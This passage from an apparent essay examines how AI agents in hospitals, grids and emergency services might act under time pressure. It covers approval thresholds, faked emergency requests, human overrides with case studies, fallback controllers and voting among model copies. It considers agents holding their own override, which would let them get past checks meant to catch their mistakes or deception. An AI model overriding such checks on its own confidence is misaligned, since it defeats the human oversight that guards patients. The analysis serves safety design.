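Some people object to multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm. If the harm *H* is a million, changing its probability *p* from one in a million to one in ten thousand raises the expected harm of acting from 1 to 100, and no hospital has enough data to tell these probabilities apart. Expected harm also treats a small loss that is sure to happen as equal to a small chance of a disaster with the same expected harm, and many people would rather avoid the risk of disaster.

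One answer is to exclude the most dangerous actions from the comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that an agent escalates if its chance of success is too low, the action would cost too much, or the action is irreversible. Any one of these is enough, so an irreversible action needs a person's approval however confident the agent is. Users of the meeting assistants could similarly bar an assistant from certain actions.

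This rule is sound for deleting files but too broad for emergencies, where withholding a drug can cause a death that is as irreversible as an injection. A better rule would require approval when the worst result of acting is far worse than the worst result of not acting. A hospital could then let an agent release one dose of an emergency drug but forbid it to switch off a ward's oxygen supply.

Approval is not always enough, because reviewers make mistakes. If *p* is 0.1, approval takes one minute and the pharmacist misses a fifth of wrong actions, refusing becomes better than asking once *H* exceeds about 4,300. Actions above that threshold need a better check, or the agent should not have access to them.

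### Faked emergencies

If claiming an emergency gets a faster or easier decision, dishonest people will claim one. American technology companies already have this problem with *emergency data requests*, which let police obtain customer data without a court order when someone's life is in danger. Krebs on Security (2022) described how criminals send such requests from hacked police email accounts. A company that refuses may leave someone to die, and one that complies may give a victim's data to a stalker or blackmailer.

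Discord, a messaging company, confirmed that it had complied with a false request after checking that it came from a genuine police account. Someone had hacked the account. In September 2026, the British financial company Revolut confirmed that it had given customer data to fraudsters who used a real government email account (Martin, 2026, *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*).

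The companies' checks did not help in these cases. A quick check that fraudsters can pass is worse than no check if it leads the agent to act when it would otherwise refuse. In the third drug cabinet example, asking is a good choice because the pharmacist catches 80% of the wrong requests. If the pharmacist only checked that the message came from a hospital account, and so missed 90% of them, asking would do at least 28.8 units of harm even with an instant answer, compared with 20 for refusing.

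The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warns that criminals use urgency to cut short a company's analysis of a request. It recommends contacting both the sender and the authority named as the request's source. The company should use a phone number it already has, since a hacker may control the email account and anything written in the message.

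An agent should also look for evidence of urgency that the sender can't easily fake. For the drug cabinet, this could be the patient's heart monitor or a nurse's badge at the bedside. Such evidence lets the agent pick out the requests that are probably genuine, instead of applying the same *p* of 0.8 to all of them. Without it, refusing every request would stop the fraud but also deny the drug to every patient who needed it.

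None of these sources estimates what share of emergency requests is false. The third example shows what would happen if that share were very high, but a company needs to measure the share among the requests it receives.

### An agent that misjudges urgency

The time limit is inversely proportional to *d*, so an agent that underestimates urgency by a factor of ten will set a limit ten times too long. For the first urgent request, it would wait up to about seven minutes instead of 43 seconds. Waiting seven minutes would cause almost 33 units of expected harm, compared with 4 for acting. If the agent overestimated urgency instead, it would release the drug without asking, which would add at most the 3.2 units of expected harm that an instant check would have prevented.

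Overestimating urgency is therefore much safer for this patient, but not in every case. When 80% of requests are wrong, an agent that thinks it has no time to ask will refuse, and lose up to 13.6 units compared with an instant check.

Horvitz and Rutledge found that Protos was also sensitive to such errors. Small changes in the assumed harm from delay sometimes changed which treatment it recommended. In some cases, making a condition more urgent even led Protos to compute for longer, because the decision threshold moved along with the probabilities it was calculating.

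The best protection is to have people who know the work set the time limits in advance. For the trauma model, surgeons estimated how delay reduced the chance of survival for several classes of injury. A hospital could do the same for each drug in the cabinet, and the agent would only need to recognise the class of each request. It could still choose the wrong class, so the hospital should test it on cases where the urgency isn't obvious, such as the slowly worsening asthma that ChatGPT Health underestimated.

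### The same error in many copies

A thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas a thousand pharmacists in a hospital would make somewhat different ones. In *DelegationBench*, the models gave the same answer all five times in 52.6% to 93.6% of scenarios. Consistency is good when the answer is right, but it also makes a wrong answer likely to recur.

Suppose 1,000 cabinets each receive one request, and each has a 10% chance of releasing a drug wrongly. If their errors are independent, about 100 releases will be wrong, and rarely more than 130. If all the errors have the same cause, there is a 90% chance that no releases are wrong and a 10% chance that all 1,000 are. The expected harm is 4,000 units either way if the harm from each release simply adds up, but often it doesn't. A hundred wrong releases may be a nuisance, while a thousand could use up a region's supply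 of the drug.

The comparison should therefore cover the whole fleet of agents, with a higher *H* for errors that could happen everywhere at once. Asking alone doesn't solve this, because a thousand simultaneous questions would overwhelm the pharmacists.

Checking a sample once the emergency had begun would also be too late. If 980 cabinets waited ten minutes while pharmacists reviewed the first 20 requests, the wait alone would cause 45 units of expected harm per delayed request, compared with 4 for acting. The hospitals need to find shared errors beforehand. They can test a new version on past emergencies and introduce it at a few sites first, so that an error the tests miss doesn't reach every cabinet on the same day.

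## Does an emergency override solve the problem?

Even a well-tested agent with sensible time limits will sometimes block an action that a patient needs. The usual remedy is to let people override the block. The override has to be quick, because a slow one helps the patient little more than a refusal would, but people who can override quickly tend to do it often, including when the block was right.

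### The main forms of override

| Form | What the user does | When someone else checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed reason | Enters a reason at the warning and continues | Later, if anyone reads the reasons | Typing a reason becomes a habit |
| Second person's release | Asks a pharmacist, supervisor or dispatcher | Before the action | The other person may be slow or absent |
| Break-glass access | Declares an emergency and gets access at once | Afterwards | The harm may already have happened |

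*Break-glass* access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, lets people override normal access limits in an emergency. For example, a doctor in an emergency department can open the record of a patient who isn't on their list, after a warning that someone will review the access. Peisert and Bishop (2010) explain in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* that this is needed because too little access stops people doing their jobs, while too much invites security breaches. They add that existing break-glass methods still have gaps.

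### Povey's case for permitting first

Povey (1999) argued in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* that security systems rarely account for the risk of refusing access. Povey's example is someone with a deadline who arrives early at work, finds that the printer's settings have changed, and can't find the administrator. Ordinary users shouldn't normally edit those settings, but it would be reasonable in this situation.

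Povey calls such actions "questionable". They need privileges that the user doesn't normally have, but they may be justified. A conventional system blocks them along with the dangerous ones. Povey's "optimistic" system still blocks dangerous actions but permits questionable ones, as follows:

1. For each procedure that users may need, an administrator certifies a second procedure that can reverse its effects.
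2. The system confirms who the user is and that the administrator has authorised them to use the procedure.
3. The system records everything needed to reconstruct and reverse the action, in a log that users can add to but not change.
4. The administrator reviews the action. If it was unjustified, the administrator reverses it, and can warn or punish the user or withdraw the privilege.

This depends on three assumptions: that most users are trustworthy, that they rarely need questionable actions, and that an administrator can repair the damage.

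In the drug cabinet example, the case for acting is much stronger if a mistake can be reversed. An agent that couldn't ask anyone about the urgent request should act if the chance of a mistake was below 71%. If someone could reverse a wrong action and cut its harm from 40 units to 5, this threshold would rise to 95%. A later review doesn't help the patient if nobody can reverse the action, though it may deter the next misuse.

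Povey suggests that permitting first may suit health care because the work is urgent and collaborative, while accounting systems need stricter control because of fraud. This is only partly right, because although a doctor can cancel a wrong order before anyone acts on it, nobody can take back an injection or make a nosy colleague forget what was in a patient's record. Break-glass access to records is still reasonable, because a breach of privacy usually does less harm than treating an unconscious patient without knowing their allergies.

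### How overrides become routine

Older research found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, and newer figures fall in the same range. Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 staff at a Boston hospital about pop-up alerts that require a response for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. A member of the information systems team considered an alert "really good" if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time. This is one person's standard, not a measured rate, but it suggests that expectations have become low.

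Khan and Schnipper also cite research at a large academic health system, where these alerts appeared 53,106 times a month in inpatient care. Clinicians spent about 71 hours a month on them, or just under five seconds per alert, which is hardly enough time to check a patient's kidney function before closing the window.

Typing a reason for an override doesn't help much if nobody uses it. One clinician in Boston said they wrote to the pharmacy to explain an override, but the same alert appeared again. Another said staff had long ago recorded itching from opioids as an allergy, so each new opioid order produced a false warning.

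Alerts accumulate because managers fear the consequences of leaving one out. Some interviewees described distrust of clinicians and worry about safety incidents or criticism from inspectors. The hospital rarely changed or removed old alerts, partly because it lacked the staff to review them.

Infusion pumps have the same problem. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) cites research on high-risk drugs in 15 hospital systems, where nurses overrode 75.8% of pump alerts. Nurses can also bypass the drug library. In one study the paper cites, they did so for 34% of infusions outside intensive care, partly because some limits were too tight. In the six intensive care units, pharmacists and nurses received immediate reports of any infusion given outside the library, and nurses used the library every time.

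Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues (2017), in *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage*, cite research in which overriding alerts got critical drugs to patients sooner. They also cite a case in which staff used an emergency mode, which skipped security checks, when there was no emergency. At the Dutch hospital they studied, the software sometimes gave staff no correct option. For example, one user needed to enter a 3.75 mg dose of prednisone but could choose only 2.5 or 5 mg. If staff work around such a fault without reporting it, the designers may never learn about it.

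The rate of harm from overrides is hard to estimate. Grissinger's *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology* counted 583 reports of medication errors involving overrides in Pennsylvania in 2013 and 2014, 77% of them at automated dispensing cabinets. A 2016 study cited in *Sentinel Event Alert 63*, from the US hospital accreditor the Joint Commission, attributed about 10% of infusion errors and policy violations to bypassing the pump or its drug library. Neither figure gives the risk of an override, because that would require also counting the overrides that went well.

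### Yilan, 2018

On 21 October 2018, an express train carrying 366 passengers entered a curve in Yilan County, Taiwan, at almost twice the speed limit and derailed. The derailment killed 18 people and injured more than 200. Thirty-one minutes earlier, the driver had turned off automatic train protection (ATP), which would have slowed the train.

The times below come from *調查報告* ("Investigation Report") by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, and *The Investigation of TRA Puyuma Derailment Case Has Been Concluded* (2019) by the Yilan District Prosecutors Office.

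| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:49 | The train sets out with faults in two of its four air compressors |
| 15:39 | Air pressure falls too low, and the train loses power for the first time |
| 16:05 | The driver reports the problem, and the dispatcher's advice is to keep going if possible |
| 16:17 | The driver turns off ATP |
| 16:25 | The driver asks to make an extra stop, and the dispatcher refuses |
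| 16:34 | Two inspectors board at Yilan station but can't find the fault |
| 16:43 | The train stops at Luodong |
| 16:49 | The train enters the curve at 141 km/h, where the limit is 75, and derails |

A train's sideways acceleration in a curve is *v*² ÷ *r*, where *v* is its speed and *r* is the curve's radius. In this curve, which had a radius of 306 metres, the acceleration was about 5.0 metres per second squared, three and a half times what it would have been at the speed limit.

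The driver turned off ATP, mistakenly believing it was causing the loss of power. ATP had been working properly, according to the Taiwan Transportation Safety Board's findings as reported by the Taipei Times (2020). The compressors were shutting down because they overheated. The driver was running late, had little training on this type of train, and was still discussing the compressors by radio seconds before the derailment. The board's chief investigator thought it almost impossible for the driver to have noticed the speed limit sign.

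The rules required the driver to report turning off ATP and to turn it on again at the next station. The Control Yuan and the prosecutors concluded that the driver did neither. Shortly after the accident, Focus Taiwan had reported that a government task force believed the driver had told someone ATP was off. Either way, ATP stayed off during the stops at Yilan and Luodong.

Dispatchers should have received an automatic alarm. The railway had decided to install one after a 2007 accident that killed five people, in which a driver had also turned off ATP without good reason. But the manufacturer delivered this type of train with the alarm unconnected, and the railway left it out of the acceptance tests. According to prosecutors, drivers reported about 600 times between 2014 and 2018 that the monitoring wasn't working. A court later acquitted the two officials charged over it.

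Working alarms on other trains had produced so many unnecessary warnings that dispatchers no longer trusted them, and the Control Yuan doubted that a working alarm on this train would have been effective. In a later report, it concluded that proper monitoring would have prevented the accident. Dispatchers had enough time, half an hour and two station stops, to have ATP turned back on, but they would have had to believe the alarm to do so.

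### Vanderbilt, 2017

On 26 December 2017, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center needed the sedative Versed for anxiety before a scan. A nurse went to an automated dispensing cabinet, which normally releases a drug only after a pharmacist approves the order. The nurse used the override, took vecuronium by mistake, and gave it to the patient.

Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, so a patient who receives it needs a ventilator. This patient didn't have one, and was brain-dead before anyone discovered the error, according to the Advisory Board (2022). The patient died the next day.

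A pharmacist had approved the Versed order ten minutes before the nurse used the override. The patient was anxious but not in danger, so a short delay would have done little harm. The override gave the nurse access to a far more dangerous drug that no doctor had ordered.

A nurse educator testified that overrides were common because the cabinets were often slow to release drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides* reports the defendant's account that the hospital had told staff to use overrides during problems with a new records system, and that this patient's care had required at least 20 in three days. If so, staff had come to treat the override as an ordinary way to get a drug, although prosecutors called using it reckless.

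The jury convicted the nurse of negligent homicide and gross neglect but not of reckless homicide, a more serious charge. The hospital's system did little to catch the nurse's mistakes. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* acknowledges that several of those mistakes were serious, but points out that the override required no second check and that the cabinet's warning was too vague. The warning described vecuronium as a drug for urgent orders, when it should have included a question about whether the patient was on a ventilator or about to be. In *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, criticised the prosecution for ignoring these failures.

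Other hospitals had similar weaknesses, according to ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes another hospital where someone confused the same two drugs, an error reported within weeks of the nurse's arrest. It also reports that ISMP proposes making staff type at least five letters of a drug's name. Few cabinets hold two drugs that start with the same five letters, so this should prevent most selection errors and add only a second or two in an emergency.

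### When an override helps

The two cases show what an override needs to be safe. They can't show that overrides do more harm than good, because fatal overrides lead to inquiries and trials, while successful ones look like ordinary care in the records.

An emergency override has to be fast enough for the emergency. The urgent patient in the drug cabinet example could wait 43 seconds for an answer, which leaves time to type a reason but probably not to phone a pharmacist. Having a second person authorize the release can be as quick as typing a reason if that person is already at the bedside.

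Overrides also have to be rare enough to review. If clinicians overrode 80% of 53,106 alerts a month, reviewers would have about 42,500 cases. At two minutes each, these would take about 1,400 hours, roughly the work of nine full-time staff. Fifty overrides would take less than two hours. A hospital with thousands of overrides therefore needs to remove bad alerts before reviews can help much.

Each override should be logged under a named person and reviewed by someone outside the department. In August 2019, less than ten months after the Yilan derailment, another Taiwanese driver missed a station, turned off ATP and reversed, while a second train entered the same section of track. The Control Yuan's *糾正案文*, a formal reprimand of the railway, describes how the driver's depot investigated the missed station but left ATP out of its findings. Headquarters learned what had happened only from a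 tip-off about four weeks later.

If the review finds that the limit is wrong, the hospital should correct it. In one study that Alamer and Alanazi cite, a hospital raised its soft limit for the blood thinner heparin from 1,500 to 1,800 units an hour, and related overrides fell by about 55%. Before raising a limit, a hospital should check that the doses nurses gave by overriding it were correct. In other cases it should correct the data instead, for example by removing a false allergy from a patient's record.

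Finally, an override should remove as little protection as possible, for as short a time as possible. Railways need a way to override ATP because a fault can strand a train, as at Wenzhou. But the driver in Taiwan who was dealing with a power fault didn't need to lose speed protection for the rest of the journey. ATP could have come back on automatically at the next station, or a simpler system could have kept the train at a safe speed, like the backup speed limiter Taiwan's railway later planned. A dispensing cabinet could restrict its override to a short list of emergency drugs and keep paralysing drugs elsewhere.

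### Should an AI agent hold the override?

An agent with its own override could get past a block when no human answers. The main argument for this is speed, because a small hospital at night may have nobody who can answer in time. In the drug cabinet example, refusing the urgent request did far more harm than acting would have. The software could also automatically log every use, along with the information the agent had at the time.

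Povey's assumptions, which were about human users, are harder to meet with an agent:

- **Trust.** A hospital can withdraw an agent's permission but can't discipline it, and anyone who deceives the agent gains the use of its override. As with the drug cabinet, false claims could become so common that acting does more harm than refusing.
- **Rarity.** A nurse might override a cabinet 20 times in three days. One agent running a thousand cabinets could make a thousand overrides in a minute, before anyone had reviewed the first.
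- **Repair.** Many emergency actions, such as giving a drug, can't be reversed.

The block may also be there to catch the agent's own mistakes. Suppose 10% of an agent's proposed doses are wrong and an independent check misses a fifth of those, so 2% of its proposals are wrong and get through. If the agent can override the check whenever it is confident, and is just as confident when it is wrong, the figure goes back to 10%. An agent that has misread a patient's weight will probably calculate the wrong dose and then conclude that the pump's limit is mistaken.

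A hospital can avoid part of this problem by writing foreseeable emergencies into the limit. For example, it could allow the cabinet to release one dose of adrenaline whenever a monitor shows a cardiac arrest. The agent would then be following a rule that people had tested, and wouldn't need an override. That still leaves the emergencies nobody foresaw, where the agent's judgement is least tested.

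For drugs, a person should usually control the override, because somebody has to be at the bedside to give the drug anyway. The agent can prepare the request so that a nurse only has to read it and press a button. As with the second AI system in the drug cabinet example, a nurse who answers within a few seconds can reduce the expected harm even if they miss half of the wrong requests. This works only if nurses see few enough requests to read each one.

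An agent could reasonably hold an override for actions that someone can reverse quickly, such as reserving an operating theatre or moving a patient up a queue. All copies of the agent should share a low cap on the number of uses, and each override should expire automatically. The hardest case is an irreversible action needed within seconds when nobody is present. Refusing could lead to a death, but an override broad enough to cover every such case would also be available to the agent whenever it was mistaken or deceived.

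## What can an agent in a hospital, a grid or an emergency service do besides stop?

An agent without an override can still do more than stop and wait. Its choices depend first on how much time it has. *Line Protection* (Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues, 2011) covers relays that must recognise a fault within a fraction of one cycle of the alternating current, on a line that the breakers must disconnect within six cycles. Grid operators have much longer. A definition in FERC's *Order Granting Clarification* (2008) gives them at most 30 minutes to end a breach of the limits protecting the wider grid. Hospitals fall in between. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) allows 60 seconds for an agent that helps nurses sort patients in an emergency department.

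| Setting | Time budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grid protection | Under 17 milliseconds to recognise a fault, 100 to clear it | Schweitzer and colleagues, at 60 hertz |
| Grid control room | 30 minutes at most | FERC |
| Cardiac arrest | Seconds to a few minutes | Brain damage begins within minutes without blood flow |
| Emergency crew calling a robotaxi company | 30 seconds to reach a person | California's AB 1777 |
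| Arrival at an emergency department | 60 seconds to judge urgency | Huang and Zhou's design target |
| Ward prescribing | One hour for suspected sepsis, longer for most routine drugs | Feldman and colleagues, for sepsis |

The agent can't use all of this time. The sepsis hour also has to cover the doctor examining the patient and the nurse preparing the drug. Grid operators have at most 30 minutes, and in Spain only 22 seconds passed between the first large trip and the loss of synchronism. A language model that answers in one second is ten times too slow for the first row but fast enough for the others.

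### Which systems advise and which act

Relays act without human approval, but they follow fixed rules. Some medical devices also act by themselves. A *closed-loop* device measures something about the patient and adjusts the treatment to match. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives examples such as ventilators that adjust oxygen and pumps that adjust blood pressure drugs. The agency expects such devices to be useful in emergencies, when staff are overloaded. The guidance has no specific recommendations on machine learning, and FDA asks manufacturers who use it to discuss their plans with the agency.

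Huang and Zhou limit the authority of their language model agents. Their emergency department agent only recommends a level of urgency, and a triage nurse makes the decision. The agent leans towards the more urgent level because sending a critically ill patient to the waiting room is a worse mistake than overrating a mild case. Another agent, which has five minutes to handle an alert on a telecom network, repairs the two least serious classes of fault itself and passes the others to a person. A grid control room could divide the work in the same way. Their examples don't include an emergency call centre, but a dispatcher could use an agent's suggested priority much as the nurse does. All of these agents are designs on paper, without results from live systems.

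An agent that only advises can still cause delay if people wait for its advice, so a triage nurse should be free to start before the recommendation arrives. Huang and Zhou also suggest removing a step from a slow agent before trying to speed up every step. They set the limit at five to seven components when the agent has minutes to respond, although their own five-minute design has nine.

### Limits that change with the patient

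The hospital in Bogotá had one upper limit for noradrenaline, which blocked both obvious typing errors and doses only slightly above the limit. A limit that depends on the patient's condition could tell some of them apart. The pump could allow a higher dose while the monitor shows dangerously low blood pressure, then return to the ordinary limit as it recovers. The FDA describes a similar arrangement for automatic oxygen delivery, with different control programs for patients whose blood oxygen is low, normal or high.

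A limit that depends on a sensor is only as reliable as the sensor, and sensors can be least accurate when the patient is sickest. FDA notes that pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, can lose accuracy at low readings. A faulty blood pressure sensor could raise the limit for a patient who doesn't need a higher dose. The hospital can reduce this risk by requiring a second measurement before the limit rises. It should also keep an outer limit that nothing can change. In FDA's example, a machine that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, about the level in ordinary air.

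Staff also have to know which limit applies. A nurse who doesn't know that the pump has relaxed its usual limit may check less carefully, expecting that limit to catch mistakes.

### Actions authorised in advance

A *standing order* is a doctor's written instruction that lets a nurse or paramedic give a particular treatment whenever certain conditions hold. Because the doctor decided in advance, when there was no hurry, nobody has to phone them first. An agent in an emergency call centre could have a similar instruction to send the nearest ambulance as soon as a caller reports that someone has collapsed and isn't breathing, while the dispatcher continues to ask questions.

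Huang and Zhou suggest that an agent check such permissions by looking first at a list of forbidden actions, then at a list of permitted ones, and referring everything else to a person. An action listed in both by mistake stays forbidden. With break-glass access, the user decides whether there is an emergency, whereas the conditions for these permissions are set beforehand.

An agent's permission to act should depend on how much harm a wrong action would do, which may have little to do with how serious the emergency is. In the telecom example, the agent may act on minor faults but must ask a person about serious ones. This makes sense if repairing a serious fault could do serious damage, but it also means that the most urgent alerts have to wait. The ambulance rule instead automates the response to the most severe cases, because the dispatcher can recall an ambulance.

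The conditions can also miss people who need help. Someone in cardiac arrest may gasp for a while, and a caller may describe this as breathing. A rule that required the words "not breathing" would leave that patient waiting, so whoever writes the rule needs to test it on recordings of real calls.

### A small step first

If an agent is unsure, it can take a small step that it can undo and check the result. On a grid where the voltage seems to be rising, it could connect one reactor, measure the voltage and decide whether to connect another. If the original reading was wrong, it can disconnect the reactor.

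If connecting each reactor took five seconds, including the measurement, an agent could have connected four in the 22 seconds before Spain lost synchronism. Red Eléctrica's reactors absorb 150 MVAr each, so four would have absorbed 600 MVAr. It is hard to know whether that would have been enough, but staff who had to switch reactors by hand could not have done it in time.

Small steps are dangerous when the effect takes time to appear. Suppose a drug takes five minutes to work and an agent gives a quarter of the usual dose every minute until the patient's blood pressure rises. Before the first quarter-dose has any effect, the agent will have given five, or 125% of the usual dose. The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider a limit on the total amount delivered, including whatever the body has not yet responded to. With such a limit, the agent would have to pause between doses.

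If an agent takes a small step first and waits to see its effect, the wait may be longer than the time available. If a patient has three minutes and the drug takes five to work, a small dose gives the agent no useful information in time. The agent still has to choose between the full dose and another treatment.

### A deadline with a default

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates a fallback with two programs that sort a list. One is fast, but nobody has been able to prove that it always works. The other is slow but proven. Sha gives the fast program a fixed time to finish, then checks whether its list is in order. If the list is late or wrong, the slow program does the sorting. The user always gets a correct list, and at worst the fast program wastes the time it was given.

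The same method works when an agent is waiting for a person. The meeting assistant that cancelled its group's weekly meeting had a time limit but a poor default. An agent also has to leave enough time for the default itself:

latest start = deadline − time the default takes − safety margin.

Suppose a grid operator must end a breach within 30 minutes, and the default is to cut off some customers. If cutting them off takes five minutes and the company wants another five in reserve, the agent can wait for the operator's decision until minute 20. The gas plant that Red Eléctrica asked to start before the blackout needed about 90 minutes to do so, so starting it could not have been the default for a 30-minute deadline.

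The agent should tell people what it will do by default and when. A dispatcher who sees that an ambulance will leave in 20 seconds can cancel the dispatch with one press or let it proceed. But busy people may let every default run because that is easiest, so a default meant for rare cases becomes the usual decision. Managers can check for this by counting how often nobody replied before the deadline.

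### A simple controller in reserve

Checking a sorted list is easy, but a flight computer often can't tell whether a command is correct. It may still be able to calculate where the command would lead. Sha's *Simplex* design uses this to let a complex controller run safely:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the command would produce.
3. If a simple, proven controller could still keep the system stable from there, the command goes ahead.
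4. Otherwise, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example of the principle. Its normal flight software is sophisticated, while its backup is based on control rules from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for over 25 years. While the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the range that the backup can handle.

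Sha also applies the idea to hospital pumps that let patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button. Nobody can prove that a patient will always press the button sensibly, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. An AI agent could be treated the same way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes this for learned controllers, which would stay in control only while the conditions for their safe use hold.

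*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways designers can gain confidence in the backup. They can verify the backup, the monitor and the switch thoroughly beforehand, or they can have the system keep calculating a safe path while it runs, so that it can always return to the most recent one.

A hospital device can have a simpler fallback. If a sensor comes loose while the device is adjusting a drug, FDA's guidance allows the device to continue at a preset level and alert the staff. For a patient who depends on a vasopressor, this is far better than stopping. But the preset dose becomes less suitable as the patient's condition changes, so the fallback mainly gives staff time to take over. FDA asks manufacturers to consider how quickly users will react. If the preset dose is safe for 10 minutes and a nurse usually needs 12 to arrive, the fallback doesn't protect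 the patient for long enough.

The nurse may also find a much sicker patient than expected, because a closed-loop device can keep blood pressure steady by giving more and more of the drug, so the blood pressure alarm never sounds. The FDA therefore wants devices to show how much drug they have delivered and to warn staff as they approach their limits.

Getting out of the fallback is another problem. In the traditional Simplex design, once the simple controller takes over, it stays in charge permanently, much as the Accolade pacemaker stays in Safety Mode. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the complex controller and retrain it to make fewer unsafe choices. Its examples include an artificial pancreas, which controls a patient's insulin. A system that returns control too early could switch back and forth between controllers, so it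 should wait until conditions are comfortably safe.

Simplex is harder to apply to a language model agent than to an aircraft, because the monitor needs a way to predict the results of actions. Engineers have equations for how an aircraft responds to its controls, but none for when a series of prescriptions or ambulance movements can no longer be corrected. A hospital or emergency service can use rougher limits instead, such as a maximum total dose or a minimum number of ambulances left in each district.

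### Reserve staff

Sometimes the agent needs a person, so the organisation has to make sure enough people are available. A queue of requests can grow quickly, as it did with San Francisco's robotaxis. An emergency service can keep extra dispatchers on call and bring them in automatically when requests start to exceed what the normal shift can handle.

If *a* requests arrive each minute, and *B* are already waiting, then to clear the queue in *T* minutes the team must answer

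*a* + *B* ÷ *T*

requests a minute.

Suppose that ten dispatchers each need two minutes to deal with a call that the agent has passed to them, so together they can handle five a minute. A storm then raises the number to eight a minute. This table shows how many extra dispatchers the centre would need to clear the queue within ten minutes of their arrival:

| Reserves arrive after | Calls waiting | Extra dispatchers needed |
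|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 | 12 |
| 30 minutes | 90 | 24 |

If the reserves are out of practice and take three minutes per call, the centre needs 18 of them instead of 12, even if they arrive after ten minutes. The FDA warns that people who leave decisions to automatic devices can lose skill in this way. Reserve dispatchers therefore need regular shifts on real calls. Some should also live or work outside the area, because a storm that causes the extra calls may block local roads or cut off local phones.

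### Ranked priorities in a fighter aircraft

An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to fly into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs steeply and then returns control. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn and was less than four seconds from death when the aircraft recovered by itself.

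Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** It must not put the aircraft or pilot in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must let the pilot fly low, fight and fly in close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which accompanies open-source versions for other aircraft, explains why preventing crashes, the system's purpose, comes last. If the system can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, a "recovery" could fly it into the ground, so the system disables itself. If it interrupted pilots too often, they would switch it off and it would prevent no crashes. When in doubt, it therefore fails open and leaves the pilot in control.

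The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) avoids most needless interruptions by waiting. Aviation Today (2018) reports that it takes control only when it is too late for the pilot to react. It can wait this long because its manoeuvres are extremely agile, as Suplisson (2015) explains in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*. Slower aircraft can't climb as steeply, so the FAA VAIL project's designs for them also consider climbing turns to the left and right. In a hospital, too, an agent that can correct a mistake in seconds can wait until the mistake is almost certain, while one that needs ten minutes has to step in earlier, with less evidence.

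In tests, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560, but it has also performed well in service. The Air Force expected it to save ten lives over the F-16 fleet's remaining service life. It had already saved ten pilots by 2020, according to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article that quotes the manufacturer.

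A hospital could similarly rank the priorities of an agent that checks prescriptions: first avoid making the patient worse, then avoid interrupting good care, then catch errors. But this order depends on a competent person being in control whenever the system stops acting. If the pilot is unconscious and the orientation sensor has failed, doing nothing is fatal. Likewise, an agent that is the only one watching a patient at night needs a fallback that keeps treatment going.

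### What voting can achieve

Auto GCAS disables itself if it can't trust a sensor. Another solution is to have several detectors and let them vote.

As with the accelerator sensors, letting either of two detectors stop an action reduces missed blocks but adds false ones, and requiring both to agree does the reverse. A majority vote of three reduces both. If each detector independently has a 1% chance of either error, at least two have to be wrong for the vote to fail, which has a probability of

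3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

The best rule depends on how much harm each error does. For the drug cabinet's first urgent patient, a false block did more harm than a missed one, so requiring both detectors to agree before blocking the drug would be better than letting either one block it alone.

Real equipment gains less because its parts are not fully independent. Schweitzer and colleagues, who work for a company that makes relays, calculated the effect for a transmission line. These are their results with normal testing:

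| Arrangement | Missed faults per million | Unneeded trips per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Basic scheme with a backup relay | 2,562 | 23.3 |
| Two full schemes, either can trip | 168 | 27.1 |
| Three schemes, two must agree | 160 | 0.9 |
| Three schemes, but two share their power supply, communications and measuring transformers | 1,464 | 10.2 |
| Three schemes, allowing for errors common to all of them | 1,170 | 2.0 |

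Sharing parts removes most of the benefit of voting. A settings or design mistake that affects all three schemes increases missed faults almost as much. Such mistakes are common. In one power company's records that the paper cites, settings errors and other human errors caused 45% of incorrect operations, while relay failures caused 4.5%. Some of the paper's inputs are estimates, including the rate of errors common to all three schemes. In the paper's results, almost all of the 160 missed faults that remain with three separate schemes come from circuit breakers that fail to interrupt the current after receiving a correct signal, which no vote can prevent.

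### Why copies of one model add little

Three copies of an AI model are like three relays with the same wrong setting. Let *p* be the chance that one copy makes a given error, and *s* the share of these errors that all the copies make together. For small *p*, a two-out-of-three vote is wrong with a probability of about

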